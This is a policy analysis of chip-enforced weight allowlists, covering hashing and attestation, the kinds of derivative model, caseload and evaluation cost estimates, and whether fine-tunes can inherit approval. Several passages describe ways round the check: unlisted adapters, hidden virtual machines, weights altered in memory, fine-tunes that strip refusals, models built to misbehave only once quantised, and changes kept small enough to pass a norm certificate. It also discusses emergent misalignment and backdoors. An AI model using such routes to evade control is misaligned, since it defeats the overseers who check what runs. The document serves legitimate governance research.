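# Approving fine-tuned and newly trained AI models under a weight allowlist

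## What a weight allowlist checks, and why a changed model needs new approval

A weight allowlist is a proposed rule under which an artificial intelligence (AI) chip loads a model only if the exact numbers that make up the model match an entry on a list of approved models. No country or chipmaker appears to operate such a list. People who have proposed such rules mostly want to keep dangerous models, and safe models altered to do harm, off the specialised chips that large models need.

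A model's weights are the numbers it uses to calculate its output. A language model predicts the next word in a text through a long chain of multiplications and additions, and the weights are the values it multiplies by. They are stored on disk as a file, and 70 billion weights at two bytes each fill 140 gigabytes. To train a model, a developer starts with random weights, runs text through the model, measures how wrong its predictions are, adjusts the weights to reduce the error, and repeats this many times. Inference means running the trained model with its weights fixed. Fine-tuning is a further, much shorter round of training on a narrower set of examples. A hospital might fine-tune a general model on its own discharge letters, but someone could also fine-tune that model to stop refusing dangerous requests.

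Training and fine-tuning change the weight file, but inference does not. Under a rule that approves exact weights, the hospital's version and the dangerous version therefore both count as models that nobody has approved yet.

### The check, step by step

The check compares fingerprints of the weights, called hashes, because comparing all 140 gigabytes with every entry on the list would be impractical. A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any length into a number of fixed length, commonly 32 bytes. The same file always gives the same hash, and if the function is sound, nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same hash.

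Tinfoil (2026), a company that hosts AI models for customers who want proof of what they are getting, describes a working version of this. Its software splits the weight file into 4-kilobyte blocks and hashes each one. It then hashes those hashes in groups of 128, and repeats the grouping until one root hash remains. A 140-gigabyte file has about 34 million blocks and needs four rounds of grouping. The tree adds only about 0.8% to the file's size, and it lets the machine check any block as it reads it, without rereading the whole file.

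The chip could then compare the model's hash with a stored list of approved hashes, or it could check for a digital signature. The approving body uses a private key to sign the hash of each model it accepts, and the chip needs only the matching public key to confirm that the signature is genuine. With signatures, the chip doesn't have to store a list that grows every day. However, approval is harder to withdraw, because an old signature continues to verify until it expires or the chip receives a notice of withdrawal.

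Model signing is already ordinary practice in the software supply chain. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) presents a shared format for it, and NVIDIA signs every model in its public catalogue in that format. NVIDIA's *Model Signature Verification* explains that the signature lets a user confirm that NVIDIA published the file and that nobody has tampered with it. An allowlist would use the same mathematics to support a much bigger claim, that some authority has judged the model fit to run.

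The machine then loads the model or refuses it. In Tinfoil's system, a part of Linux called dm-verity intercepts every read from the disk, hashes the block and compares it with the hash tree. If one bit is wrong, the read fails and the inference software never receives the block. Android phones have protected their system software this way since 2013. Loading from a fast disk takes about 80% longer in the worst case, but the model runs at full speed once loaded. Hashing will not make approval slow, since packaging the 554-gigabyte model Kimi K2 took 13 minutes and 25 seconds and only had to be done once.

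The last step is to prove to a remote party, such as a regulator, that the check happened, without relying on the operator's word. Hardware makers offer a trusted execution environment (TEE) for this purpose, a hardware-isolated area whose contents the machine's operator should be unable to read or alter. *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (Gloria Z, 2026) describes the procedure, which is called remote attestation. As the TEE starts up, the hardware hashes the software it loads and records the result, called a measurement. The remote party sends a fresh random number for the chip to include in its report, so that the operator cannot reuse an old one. The hardware signs the report, which also contains the measurement, with a key that traces back to a secret inside that particular chip. The remote party then checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificates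 and compares the measurement with the value it expected.

Attestation covers what the machine loaded at start-up, but weights usually arrive later. Tinfoil handles this by placing the expected root hash in the start-up command, which the hardware does measure. The signed report then shows that the system could not have read any other weights, but it covers only one TEE. Gloria Z points out that the operator could start a second virtual machine (a simulated computer) on the same hardware and run a different model there, out of sight of the first. This hardly matters to a Tinfoil customer, but it is nearly the whole problem for an allowlist, because the rule has to bind everything the chip does.

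A chip also has no built-in way to distinguish weights from other data. An operator could pass off a forbidden model's weights as ordinary data, or load approved weights and then alter them in memory. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) proposes that operators declare, for each job, whether it is training or inference and which memory locations hold the weights. Someone then has to check the declarations. In practice, enforcing a list of approved weights also requires control over the code that handles them.

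### One changed weight

If one weight in the 140-gigabyte file changes from 0.5 to about 0.504, the next value up in bfloat16 (a common two-byte format), only one bit of the file differs. That bit changes the hash of its block and every hash above it in the tree, including the root. About half of the root's 256 bits differ, as they would between two random numbers, even though the model's answers would almost certainly be the same as before.

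If a fine-tune removes the model's refusals, its root hash also differs from the parent's in about half of the bits. Someone with only the three hashes could not tell which copy had the rounding error and which had its refusals removed. Finding out how much a model's behaviour has changed requires running and testing it.

If the fingerprint tolerated small changes, an attacker could search for a harmful change small enough to pass. Gloria Z describes a related problem. If the hashing scheme doesn't precisely specify the order of the values, or if the check runs before the software compresses the weights for use, someone could build two models with significantly different properties and the same hash, without breaking the hash function. The check is useful because it is strict, but that strictness also means many harmless files would fail it.

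### The kinds of changed model

A derivative is any model made by changing the weights of an approved model, called its parent. New files that aren't derivatives get onto the list in other ways. The example parent in the table has 70 billion weights and takes up 140 gigabytes.

| Kind | How someone makes it | What happens to the file |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tune | Further training of all the weights | Same size; any value may differ |
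| Adapter | Training a small set of added weights and leaving the parent's alone | Parent file identical; a second, much smaller file sits beside it |
| Merge | Averaging or otherwise combining the weights of several models | Usually the same size; most values differ, with no training at all |
| Quantised copy | Rounding each weight to fewer bits | About 35 gigabytes at four bits per weight, plus some scaling factors |
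| Format conversion | Rewriting the same values for different software | Same values, different bytes |
| Distilled model | Training another model on the parent's outputs | A separate file of any size |
| New checkpoint | Saving the weights during or at the end of training | Same size as the previous save; most values differ |

An adapter can change a model's behaviour without changing the parent model's file. In the usual method, the developer leaves a large grid of weights W as it is and trains two thin grids, B and A, whose product has the same shape as W. The model then computes with W + BA. If W is 8,192 by 8,192, it holds about 67 million weights. If B is 8,192 by 16 and A is 16 by 8,192, together they hold about 262,000, or 0.4% as many. A chip that hashed only the parent's file would find it on the list and load it, although the model's answers depend on W + BA. So the list has to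 include combinations of parent and adapter, or the chip has to refuse any adapter without its own entry. The developer can also add BA into W permanently, which produces a full-size file with a new hash and essentially the same behaviour.

The simplest merge of two models takes each pair of matching weights and computes a·w₁ + (1 − a)·w₂, where a is the share of the first model. Changing a from 0.50 to 0.51 produces a different model with a different hash. Merging needs no training data and little computing, so a hobbyist with two approved parents can produce unlisted models about as fast as a disk can write them.

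Format conversions give the least reason for a new review, and they may not need one. If the authority hashes the values in an agreed order and layout, some differences in packaging no longer change the hash. Tinfoil already does a little of this by standardising the folder structure, so that independent rebuilds produce the same root hash. This doesn't work for quantised copies, because their values are different.

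A distilled model need not contain any of its parent's weights, so it is not strictly a derivative, and an allowlist treats it as a new model. This also makes its ancestry hard to establish. When Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, accused the Beijing company Moonshot AI of using distillation to train its model Kimi K3, SiliconANGLE noted that there was no evidence that K3 had been trained using Mythos, one of Anthropic's most powerful models. Comparing hashes would not help settle such a dispute.

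Training changes a model's weights at every step, so a chip that enforced the allowlist literally would have to stop after the first update. Evaluators have a similar problem because they must run a model before deciding whether to approve it. Any workable version of the rule therefore needs some kind of provisional licence that permits running unapproved weights in a confined setting, for training or evaluation only.

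### How far the idea has got

The most direct statement of the proposal is *What If We Enforced AI Model Safety At the Level Of GPUs?*, an August 2026 post on LessWrong, a discussion forum with many readers in AI safety. The post's concern is open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Companies can watch for misuse of models they keep on their own servers, but nobody watches downloaded copies. The post proposes that GPUs (graphics processing units, the chips that run most large models) refuse any model without a safety certificate, much as browsers look for a certificate before trusting a website.

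The comparison with websites makes approving models look easier than it is. A basic web certificate requires proof that the applicant controls the address, which software can check within moments, but nobody has a similar test for whether a model is safe. The author concedes this and proposes checking integrity instead, assuming that the original releases have decent safeguards and allowing only those to run. The author also asks how researchers and hobbyists would then run harmless custom models.

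The post's one concession is to apply the rule only to dangerously powerful models, such as those at or above ASL-3, a level in Anthropic's scheme that calls for stronger safeguards. This would exempt a great many small models but would not help anyone who wants to customise a powerful one. The chip also cannot determine how capable an unlisted model is, because the file carries no reliable capability label. The exemption would therefore need a proxy that hardware can measure, such as the number of weights.

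The author suggests putting the check into CUDA, NVIDIA's software for programming its GPUs, and mentions having built a proof of concept on an AMD TEE. A commenter would prefer to build the check into the chip itself. The Substack author andrekramermsc proposes chips that accept weights, and later changes to them, only if the developer has published them.

*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes a more detailed hardware design, with thousands of small security circuits spread through each chip. Each circuit generates a random number and sends it to an authority, which returns a signed licence valid only for that number. The licence adds to an allowance that every operation draws down, and when the allowance reaches zero, the circuit stops doing its share of the chip's work. Ten thousand such circuits would take up about 0.5% of the area of a current AI chip. As designed,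 they control only whether the chip can compute, regardless of which model it is running. Licensing specific model weights is a sensible extension, but the paper mentions it in a single sentence on future work and gives no design.

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, come closer to the full rule. They consider chips that run only code certified by an international authority, possibly as specific as one named model on one type of server. They rate the feasibility as medium and estimate it would take two to five years, but say similar restrictions could be very difficult to make robust on existing hardware. Such a check could run on the separate guarantee processor proposed in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), which would sit between the AI chip and the outside world inside a tamper-proof enclosure.

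Current chips do much less. NVIDIA says that attestation of its GPUs proves the hardware is genuine and runs authentic NVIDIA firmware, the low-level software that operates the chip. An answer on the company's developer forum, under *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, says the signed measurements include start-up firmware, fuses (settings burned into the chip) and the firmware that the driver loads. It does not list model weights. Tinfoil's product does cover weights, but through software around the GPU, and the party deploying the model picks the hash. The closest thing to outright refusal in wide use is probably the iPhone, whose chips block unauthorised apps. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report from the Washington think tank CNAS, notes this example and warns that commercial versions of these technologies are not usually designed to resist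 a well-resourced attacker with physical access to the hardware.

Whoever holds the keys that sign approvals would decide what the chips can run. The related licensing proposals give that role to a regulator, the manufacturer or, in Petrie's design, several independent parties who must act together.

### Four routes onto the list

A harmless fine-tune still needs a way onto the list. Under pre-approval review, an outside body evaluates each model before its weights may run in ordinary use. Under self-certification, the maker declares that the model meets the rules, the weights go on the list at once, and audits follow. A certified training enclave is an attested facility that trains models by approved procedures and signs the weights it produces. An inference-only restriction lets controlled chips run listed models but not train or modify any model.

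Three measures matter in choosing among them. Approval latency is the time from finished weights to permission to run them in ordinary use, which could be seconds or months. Evaluation cost covers the computing and expert labour for each decision. Loopholes are ways to run a harmful model despite the allowlist, such as loading an unlisted adapter on top of an approved parent.

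## How many models are produced and what it costs to evaluate one

The work of running an allowlist depends on how many models people make and how thoroughly someone tests each one. The best public evidence on numbers comes from Hugging Face, a website where developers publish models for others to download and modify. Its catalogue of public models grew from 2.43 million to 2.96 million between January and August 2026, according to theCUBE Research's *State of Open Models in 2026* (2026), a net gain of about 2,500 models a day. The pace may have been higher in 2025, when *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* (2025) put it at more than 100,000 a month, or about 3,300 a day.

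Hugging Face hosts more than three million models by NVIDIA's count, according to Diario TI's *Hugging Face proyecta 100 millones de desarrolladores tras el acuerdo con Nvidia* (2026). NVIDIA agreed in September 2026 to buy Hugging Face. If the purchase goes through, a company whose chips would do much of the enforcement would also own the main catalogue of models that need approval.

### What kinds of model they are

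Nobody has a reliable breakdown of the whole catalogue into fine-tunes, adapters, merges and quantised copies, mainly because most uploaders don't record how they made their models. *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* found that fewer than 30% name a parent. In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) built family trees from the records of 1.86 million models, but could count only the parent links that uploaders had recorded.

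One family tree in the data starts from IBM's Granite 3.1 and contains 146 derivatives over five generations. IBM's original has 18 direct children, five of them fine-tunes and 13 quantised copies. Only two of the 18, both fine-tunes, have children. Some lines of descent elsewhere in the data run to nearly 40 generations.

Only partial figures exist for the separate kinds. Quantised copies are the easiest to count, because most of them use GGUF, a file format for running models on ordinary computers. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue (2026), posted figures from the company's internal AI agent showing about 5,100 new GGUF models a month from October to February, then about 9,200 a month, or roughly 300 a day, in March and April. The original developers make almost none of these copies. Of 28,531 GGUF conversions of Qwen, a model family from the Chinese company Alibaba, Qwen's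 own team published 54, according to The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), which summarises a report Hugging Face released in August.

Laufer and colleagues found merges considerably rarer than the other kinds of derivative, yet *Model Merging* (2026) estimates that they make up about 30% of the models on Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard. Both can be true, since people enter models they expect to score well, which makes the leaderboard a poor sample of ordinary uploads. According to *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models*, most fine-tuned models that generate text or images now use adapters, while models that only classify things almost always get full fine-tuning.

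It is unclear what should count as a "derivative", and published counts for Qwen vary widely. In March 2026 Hugging Face (2026) counted more than 113,000 Qwen derivatives, or more than 200,000 including every model with a Qwen tag. Its August report, which Constellation Research (2026) quotes, gives 151,448, with 180 to 210 new ones every day. Alibaba told Fortune (2026) that the number was above 300,000. Anyone forecasting an allowlist authority's workload would have to decide what counts as a derivative, but the authority itself would not, because every distinct file needs an entry whatever its ancestry.

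### Which ones people use

Very few of these models are downloaded often. TheCUBE Research attributes 99.2% of downloads to 1.5% of repositories (the folders in which Hugging Face stores models), or about 44,000 models. Hugging Face found in March that the 200 most downloaded models accounted for 49.6% of downloads. It also reported that about half of all models had fewer than 200 lifetime downloads, while theCUBE Research's later figure is 85.6%. Growth in the number of models can't explain the gap, because even if nobody had downloaded any model added in 2026, the share would have risen only to about 60%. The two sources probably used different definitions.

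Downloads are a poor guide to danger, so an authority that reviewed only the popular 44,000 models could miss dangerous ones. A large model with its refusals removed might have only one download, by the person who wants to misuse it. Models with fewer than one billion weights account for 83% of all-time downloads among repositories that declare a size, and models above 100 billion account for about 1%. The small model all-MiniLM-L6-v2, which nobody considers a threat, turns sentences into lists of numbers for use in search and had about 1.55 billion downloads in seven months.

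Exempting small models, as the LessWrong post proposes, would put most model downloads outside the rule. Download shares don't show how many models exist at each size, so it is unknown how many of the 2,500 models added each day would still be covered.

### What the public counts miss

Companies keep many models private. According to The Decoder, Delangue said that Hugging Face hosted nearly as many private models as public ones. He said this when the site was much smaller, but if the ratio still holds, the site gains roughly 5,000 models a day, counting both public and private ones.

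Even that leaves out models that never reach Hugging Face, such as a bank's fine-tune on its own servers, a version of a closed model that its developer has customised for one client, or the checkpoints that developers save during training and never publish. A chip enforcing an allowlist would stop all of these too.

Repositories are also a poor unit for counting approvals. One GGUF repository often holds the same model rounded to four, five and eight bits, and each version would need its own entry. But an exact copy of a listed model needs no new approval, however many people upload it. An authority would need the number of distinct weight files across the site, which nobody seems to have counted.

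### What it costs to make a derivative

A common rule of thumb for training compute is

compute = 6 × parameters × training tokens

where the parameters are, for this purpose, the model's weights and a token is a word or part of a word. The unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. For each token, every weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition as the model makes its prediction, which is two FLOP. Working out how to adjust the weights takes about four more.

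Suppose a developer tunes a model of 8 billion parameters on 10 million tokens, or roughly 7.5 million English words. The compute is 6 × (8 × 10^9) × 10^7 = 4.8 × 10^17 FLOP. If an H100, a widely used NVIDIA data-centre chip, runs at about 40% of its rated peak, it does about 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second. The job takes one H100 1,200 seconds, or 20 minutes.

The OECD's page on *Hugging Face* calculates the cost of chip time by multiplying the seconds by the chip's hourly price and dividing by 3,600. At an assumed rental price of $3 an hour, this fine-tune costs $1.

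This calculation doesn't account for memory. Full fine-tuning usually needs about 16 bytes per weight, or 128 gigabytes here, and a standard H100 has 80. The developer could split the job between two chips for about ten minutes each or train an adapter on one, and neither option would change the price by much. An adapter also needs about a third less arithmetic, because the chip can skip calculating adjustments to the parent's weights.

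A small company can still afford larger jobs. Tuning a 70-billion-parameter model on one billion tokens takes 4.2 × 10^20 FLOP, or about 290 chip-hours, and costs around $875. Merging models takes almost no compute. Averaging two 8-billion-parameter models takes two multiplications and one addition per weight, or 2.4 × 10^10 FLOP, which an H100 could do in well under a thousandth of a second.

Many of these models therefore cost less to produce than the electricity and staff time spent deciding what to do with them, and evaluators have no comparable way to reduce their own costs.

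### What it costs to test one

Evaluating a model can mean anything from running a script overnight to having specialists spend a month trying to get dangerous help out of it. Three tiers of evaluation are enough to compare the approval routes, and only the middle tier has a published budget.

The cheapest tier is an automated test battery, in which software sends the model a fixed set of questions and requests to test its abilities and refusals, and a second model grades the replies. Running a model takes about two FLOP per parameter per token, so if the battery uses 20 million tokens, an 8-billion-parameter model needs 3.2 × 10^17 FLOP, less than the fine-tune did. Chips are much less efficient at generating text than at training. At a tenth of the training speed, the battery takes a little over two hours on one H100 and costs about $7. A 70-billion-parameter model would cost about $58.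 Including grading, the battery is assumed to cost $100 and take three hours, with larger models spread over several chips.

A cheap set of tests may understate what a model can do, because many recent models score higher when they generate more text before answering, which costs more. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that scores on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, had levelled off among models that cost less than a fixed amount to test. Much of the improvement in the top scores came with higher spending. On SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) and AIME (competition mathematics), however, scores grew at similar rates whatever the budget, and the best scores rose only 12% and 14% faster than they did after adjusting for cost. The GPQA-Diamond result is more worrying for an allowlist, because the person who later runs the model can spend more than the evaluator did.

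The middle tier consists of long agent tasks, in which the model works alone for hours or days, using tools and running code. Epoch AI (2026), a research organisation that tracks AI progress, runs one such test, FrontierMath Erdős, which consists of 68 mathematics problems that were still open in August 2026. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) explain that Bloom chose them from 652 open problems for their interest and difficulty. Epoch AI gives a model one try at each problem, capped at $300 and 72 hours. The maximum cost is therefore 68 × $300 = $20,400 per model, or $102,000 for the five AI systems in the paper. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, one of the five, scored 3%.

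An allowlist authority would be more interested in testing safety than mathematics. It might ask the model to break into a practice network or copy itself to another machine. The budget for Epoch's mathematics test applies reasonably well to such tasks, but its marking method may not. Epoch uses a program called Lean to check whether each proof is valid, so nobody has to judge the answer. After a failed break-in, someone may need to read the record to find out whether the model was unable to do the task or declined to try.

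Small models may not be much cheaper to test this way, either. An H100 at $3 an hour costs $216 for 72 hours, so 68 tasks would cost $14,688 if the evaluator gave each one its own chip for the full time. The assumed cost for this tier is $20,000, and the assumed time is three days with all the tasks running at once.

The most expensive tier is expert-led testing for dangerous capabilities. Biologists, chemists and security specialists question the model, look for ways around its refusals, and judge whether its help would make a real difference to an attacker. Published prices for this work are scarce, so our estimate of $200,000 is a guess. It assumes five specialists working for four weeks, or 800 hours, at $200 an hour. That comes to $160,000, plus $40,000 for computing and other expenses.

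| Tier | Assumed cost per model | Assumed duration | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated test battery | $100 | 3 hours | Arithmetic on an assumed 20 million tokens |
| Long agent tasks | $20,000 | 3 days | Epoch AI's budget for 68 problems |
| Expert-led testing | $200,000 | 4 weeks | Assumed team of five specialists |

The durations cover only the testing, not any wait for an evaluator. Four weeks is already a long time for an open model. Hugging Face reports that interest tends to peak almost immediately after release and lasts about six weeks on average, so a model that experts tested for four weeks before anyone could run it might be out of date within a few weeks of approval.

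### The example caseload

The routes can be compared on the same example caseload, an assumed day of 1,000 submissions: 600 adapters and light fine-tunes, 250 quantised copies, 130 merges, 19 heavy fine-tunes and one newly trained model. A light fine-tune is similar to the $1 job above, and a heavy one uses a billion tokens or more.

The daily total is deliberately low. Hugging Face's public catalogue alone grows by about two and a half times as many models a day, and Qwen derivatives would make up about a fifth of the total. The lower number allows for a rule that exempts small models, though how many models such a rule would exempt is unknown.

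The mix of model types is an even rougher estimate. The caseload includes 250 quantised copies, or 25% of the total. Delangue's figure of about 300 GGUF models a day already exceeds that count, but it is only about 12% of the catalogue's daily growth. The 130 merges are a larger share than Laufer and colleagues observed, since they found merges to be rare, and a smaller share than the 30% on the leaderboard. That is probably too many merges for a typical day of uploads. The 600 adapters and light fine-tunes are consistent with the general move towards adapters, but that number doesn't come from any source.

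One newly trained model a day is a reasonable middle estimate. The AI Wire reports that AMD and NVIDIA each published more than 200 open models in the first seven months of 2026, or about two a day between them. However, many of those may be reworked versions of other companies' models. According to the same summary, most American releases above 100 billion parameters build on Chinese ones. Newly trained models make up only one submission in 1,000, so an error in this estimate hardly affects the total.

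The table gives the daily bill for testing every submission at each tier.

| Kind of submission | Number a day | Automated battery | Long agent tasks | Expert-led testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adapters and light fine-tunes | 600 | $60,000 | $12 million | $120 million |
| Quantised copies | 250 | $25,000 | $5 million | $50 million |
| Merges | 130 | $13,000 | $2.6 million | $26 million |
| Heavy fine-tunes | 19 | $1,900 | $380,000 | $3.8 million |
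| Newly trained models | 1 | $100 | $20,000 | $200,000 |
| Total | 1,000 | $100,000 | $20 million | $200 million |

The automated battery would cost $36.5 million a year, which a national regulator could plausibly afford. Long agent tasks would cost $7.3 billion a year and expert-led testing $73 billion. Experts would be testing 28,000 models at any moment, even with no backlog. If models arrived as fast as Hugging Face's public catalogue grows, all of these figures would be about two and a half times as large.

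Who pays for evaluation affects who can take part. If the authority pays, a person could spend $1,000 on 1,000 light fine-tunes and leave it with a $20 million bill for agent tests. Charging applicants would prevent that, but a hobbyist with a $1 fine-tune would then face a fee of $100 for the lightest test and $20,000 for the next level, an agent test. Most hobbyists would presumably give up at that price.

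In the assumed caseload, adapters, light fine-tunes, quantised copies and merges account for 98% of the cost at every tier. If experts evaluated only the 20 heavy fine-tunes and new models, the expert tier would cost $4 million a day instead of $200 million. This saving depends on being able to tell, without expensive testing, that the other 980 are the minor changes their makers say they are.

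## Whether a derivative can keep its parent's approval

The cheapest approval rule would let a derivative keep its parent's approval if the change was small enough. The authority would evaluate the parent once and then check only the size of each change, which costs almost nothing compared with a $100 test battery. The rule makes sense only if a small change leaves a model about as safe as before.

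### What fine-tuning does to a safe model

Before releasing its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, OpenAI tested what a skilled attacker with a large computing budget could do by fine-tuning it. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins et al., 2025) reports that after some further training, the model almost never refused unsafe requests and kept its scores on general tests such as GPQA. On Gryphon Free Response, a biology test, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the fine-tuned version scored above human experts.

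Wallace and colleagues also tried to make the model as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, with less dramatic results. The biology version scored below o3, a closed OpenAI model of the time, on all but one of OpenAI's internal biology tests, where it led by one point. It fell short of human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols. In outside tests by SecureBio, a non-profit, it was roughly level with o3 and 3 to 5 points ahead of DeepSeek R1-0528, a Chinese open-weight model. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's safety advisers concluded that neither version reached OpenAI's "High" risk level. In biology, that level means giving a novice meaningful help towards creating a known biological threat.

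A parent's refusals are poor evidence about its derivatives, but its capabilities may be better evidence. An authority could itself attack each parent and approve it only if the worst version the authority can produce is still acceptable. Derivatives made with no more training than the authority used could then inherit approval with some justification. Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker with a seven-figure budget for chip time. If the authority spent $1 million on each new parent, one parent a day would cost $365 million a year. That is expensive, but much less than the $120 million a day it would cost to have experts test the caseload's 600 daily adapters and light fine-tunes.

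Worst-case testing depends on the evaluator being at least as good as later attackers. OpenAI used its best training methods of 2025, but someone with better methods or data might elicit more capability from the same model. Worst-case testing also helps little with the most powerful parents. If only a model's refusals keep it from doing something dangerous, its worst-case version will be dangerous, and the parent will fail.

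Some developers try to build safeguards that survive fine-tuning. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) note in *Deep Ignorance* that attackers can usually undo existing safeguards within several hundred training steps. They tried instead to keep models from learning dangerous knowledge in the first place, by filtering documents related to biological threats out of the training data. They trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch this way, on 550 billion tokens each. The strictest filter removed 8.42% of the documents in the main training set. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of threat-related text, more than ten times as much as models with safeguards added after training, and lost no general ability that the researchers could detect.

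This is probably the best available argument for giving some parents' derivatives more freedom than others. But 300 million tokens of training on a model this size would cost only about $26 at the prices assumed earlier, so an attacker could easily afford more. The filtered models could still use dangerous information that someone put in the prompt or a search tool retrieved. None of the defences in the study withstood fine-tuning combined with such retrieval.

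The filtering probably has to be thorough as well, because a model trained on half as much biology text can still learn a lot of biology. OpenAI cut the text in several biology datasets for gpt-oss by about half, and Wallace and colleagues found no substantial effect when they compared its biology scores with those of o4-mini, which had no such cut.

A fine-tune can also do harm that its maker never intended. In emergent misalignment, training on a narrow task makes a model behave badly on questions outside that task. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that some test questions were affected much more than others. They tried several learning schedules for one such fine-tune, but found no strong run that learned the task equally well while staying better aligned overall. A maker could therefore sincerely describe their model as a narrow, harmless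 change and be wrong, and choosing gentler training settings might not help.

Zhang and colleagues also found that a model's internal activity on a test question before the narrow fine-tuning could help predict how well aligned its answer would be afterwards. If this holds for other models, an authority could study each parent once and work out which questions its derivatives are most likely to fail. Without such predictions, a test battery has to cover many subjects unrelated to the fine-tune.

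### Quantised copies and merges

A quantised copy is easier to check because anyone can reproduce it. The applicant names the parent, the conversion program and its settings. The authority runs the program and compares hashes, and if they match, the applicant has added nothing. This requires a program that gives exactly the same result every time. Some methods also use a sample of text to decide how to round the weights, so the applicant would have to submit the sample too, and could influence the result by choosing it.

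Rounding still changes behaviour. At four bits, each weight can take only 16 values before scaling, so most weights move at least a little. A malicious developer might train a parent that behaves well at full precision and badly once rounded. The authority can guard against this by testing each parent at the common precisions, say eight, five and four bits. That adds three $100 test batteries per parent, however many people later upload copies.

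The authority can reproduce a merge in the same way, given the parents and the proportions. Suppose two models come from the same original, with changes Δ₁ and Δ₂ to its weights. A merge that takes a share a of the first has the change

Δ = aΔ₁ + (1 − a)Δ₂

If a is between 0 and 1, the merged model's change from the original can't be larger than the larger of the two changes it combines. So if both models were close enough to the original to inherit approval, the merged model is too.

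A merged model doesn't necessarily behave like something in between the two models it was made from. A language model's layers include non-linear steps, so averaging the weights of two models doesn't average their answers. Two models that both refuse a request could produce a merge that doesn't. If the two weren't derived from the same original, the merge isn't a small change to any existing model, and reproducing it shows only how someone made it.

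### Proving that a change is small

When a derivative's weights are public, the authority can subtract the parent's weights and measure the difference. A company that wants to keep its weights secret needs another method. *Fine-Tuning Integrity for Modern Neural Networks* (Shang and Chen, 2026) proposes certificates that would let the company prove a limit on the change without revealing the weights. These certificates are zero-knowledge proofs, so the checker learns only that the claim is true.

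The limits apply to Δ = W* − W, where W is a block of the parent's weights and W* is the same block after the change. A norm limit restricts the overall size of Δ. A rank limit requires Δ to have the form BA, as an adapter does. A sparsity limit restricts how many weights may change. A policy can set different limits for different parts of the model.

The maker begins by publishing a commitment to each set of weights. A commitment works like a sealed envelope, since it fixes the contents without showing them. What happens next depends on the limit:

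- For the norm, the procedure generates random lists of plus and minus signs, with one sign for each weight. The maker applies the signs to the changes, adds them up and proves that every total is below a threshold. Small changes give small totals.
- For the rank, the maker encodes W, W* and the columns and rows of B and A as polynomials and commits to them. The checker picks a random point and asks for each polynomial's value there. If Δ really equals BA, the values satisfy a simple equation. If it doesn't, they almost certainly won't.
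- For sparsity, the maker commits to a hidden list of the changed weights. The checker then compares randomly weighted sums of the two models. Any change missing from the list almost certainly makes the sums disagree.

Shang and Chen built a prototype and tested it on a model with 7 billion parameters. Making the full proof took 8.2 minutes on one NVIDIA A100, an older data-centre chip. Checking it took about 0.31 seconds, so an authority could check 600 fine-tunes in about three minutes. The proof was 3.8 megabytes, while a general-purpose proof of the same facts would have exceeded a gigabyte. Shang and Chen say that scaling to 70 billion parameters or more remains an engineering problem.

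The norm certificate looks weaker than its paper claims. The paper reports that the certificate reliably rejects any change more than 10% above the limit, but the paper's formulas don't support this. With the example limit of 0.05 and an error rate of about one in a billion, the threshold for each randomly signed total of the weight changes is nearly eight times the limit. If someone changes a single weight by seven times the limit, every total is plus or minus seven times the limit, whatever the signs. That is below the threshold, so the change always passes. A stricter limit would close this gap but also reject some ordinary fine-tunes whose changes are spread over many weights.

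The rank certificate suits adapters that stay in their own files. If a developer merges BA into W and saves the result in a two-byte format, each weight gets rounded. The difference between the two files is then BA plus small rounding errors, which will generally break an exact rank limit. The authority would also have to make sure that the weights in the sealed envelope are the ones whose hash goes on the list.

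Even a perfect certificate would prove only that the weights changed by a limited amount. Shang and Chen acknowledge this and recommend behavioural testing as well. They cite studies in which inserting backdoors or removing safeguards usually took larger or more complex weight changes than ordinary fine-tuning. They suggest setting the norm limit at two to three times the size of ordinary changes. That would catch careless attackers, but someone who knows the limit can train a model to stay within it.

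An adapter shows how much room a tight limit leaves. Take a square block of 4,096 × 4,096 weights, or 16,777,216 in all. A rank-16 adapter for this block has one grid of 4,096 × 16 and another of 16 × 4,096:

2 × 4,096 × 16 = 131,072 parameters

The developer can adjust 131,072 numbers for each block, equal to 0.78% of the number of weights in the block. But the product BA is a full 4,096 × 4,096 grid, so the adapter can change every weight in the block, and a large model has hundreds of such blocks. Whether a model refuses a request can depend on a narrow difference between the scores of two possible first words, and a small change can reverse it.

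### Measuring the change by compute

European regulators use a different measure, the amount of compute used to make the change. The EU's AI Act places duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose model, and someone who modifies another company's model may become a provider too. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), this should happen only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's practical test is whether the modification used more than a third of the compute used to train the original.

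The 8-billion-parameter example falls far below that line. If the parent was trained on 15 trillion tokens, its training took

6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP

and a third of that is 2.4 × 10²³. The $1 fine-tune used 4.8 × 10¹⁷, which is 500,000 times less. To cross the line, the developer would have to train on more than 5 trillion tokens and spend about $500,000.

If the modifier doesn't know how much compute the original took and can't estimate it, the threshold is instead a third of 10²⁵ FLOP for models that the Act classes as posing systemic risk, and a third of 10²³ FLOP for others. Our example used about 1/70,000 of the second amount.

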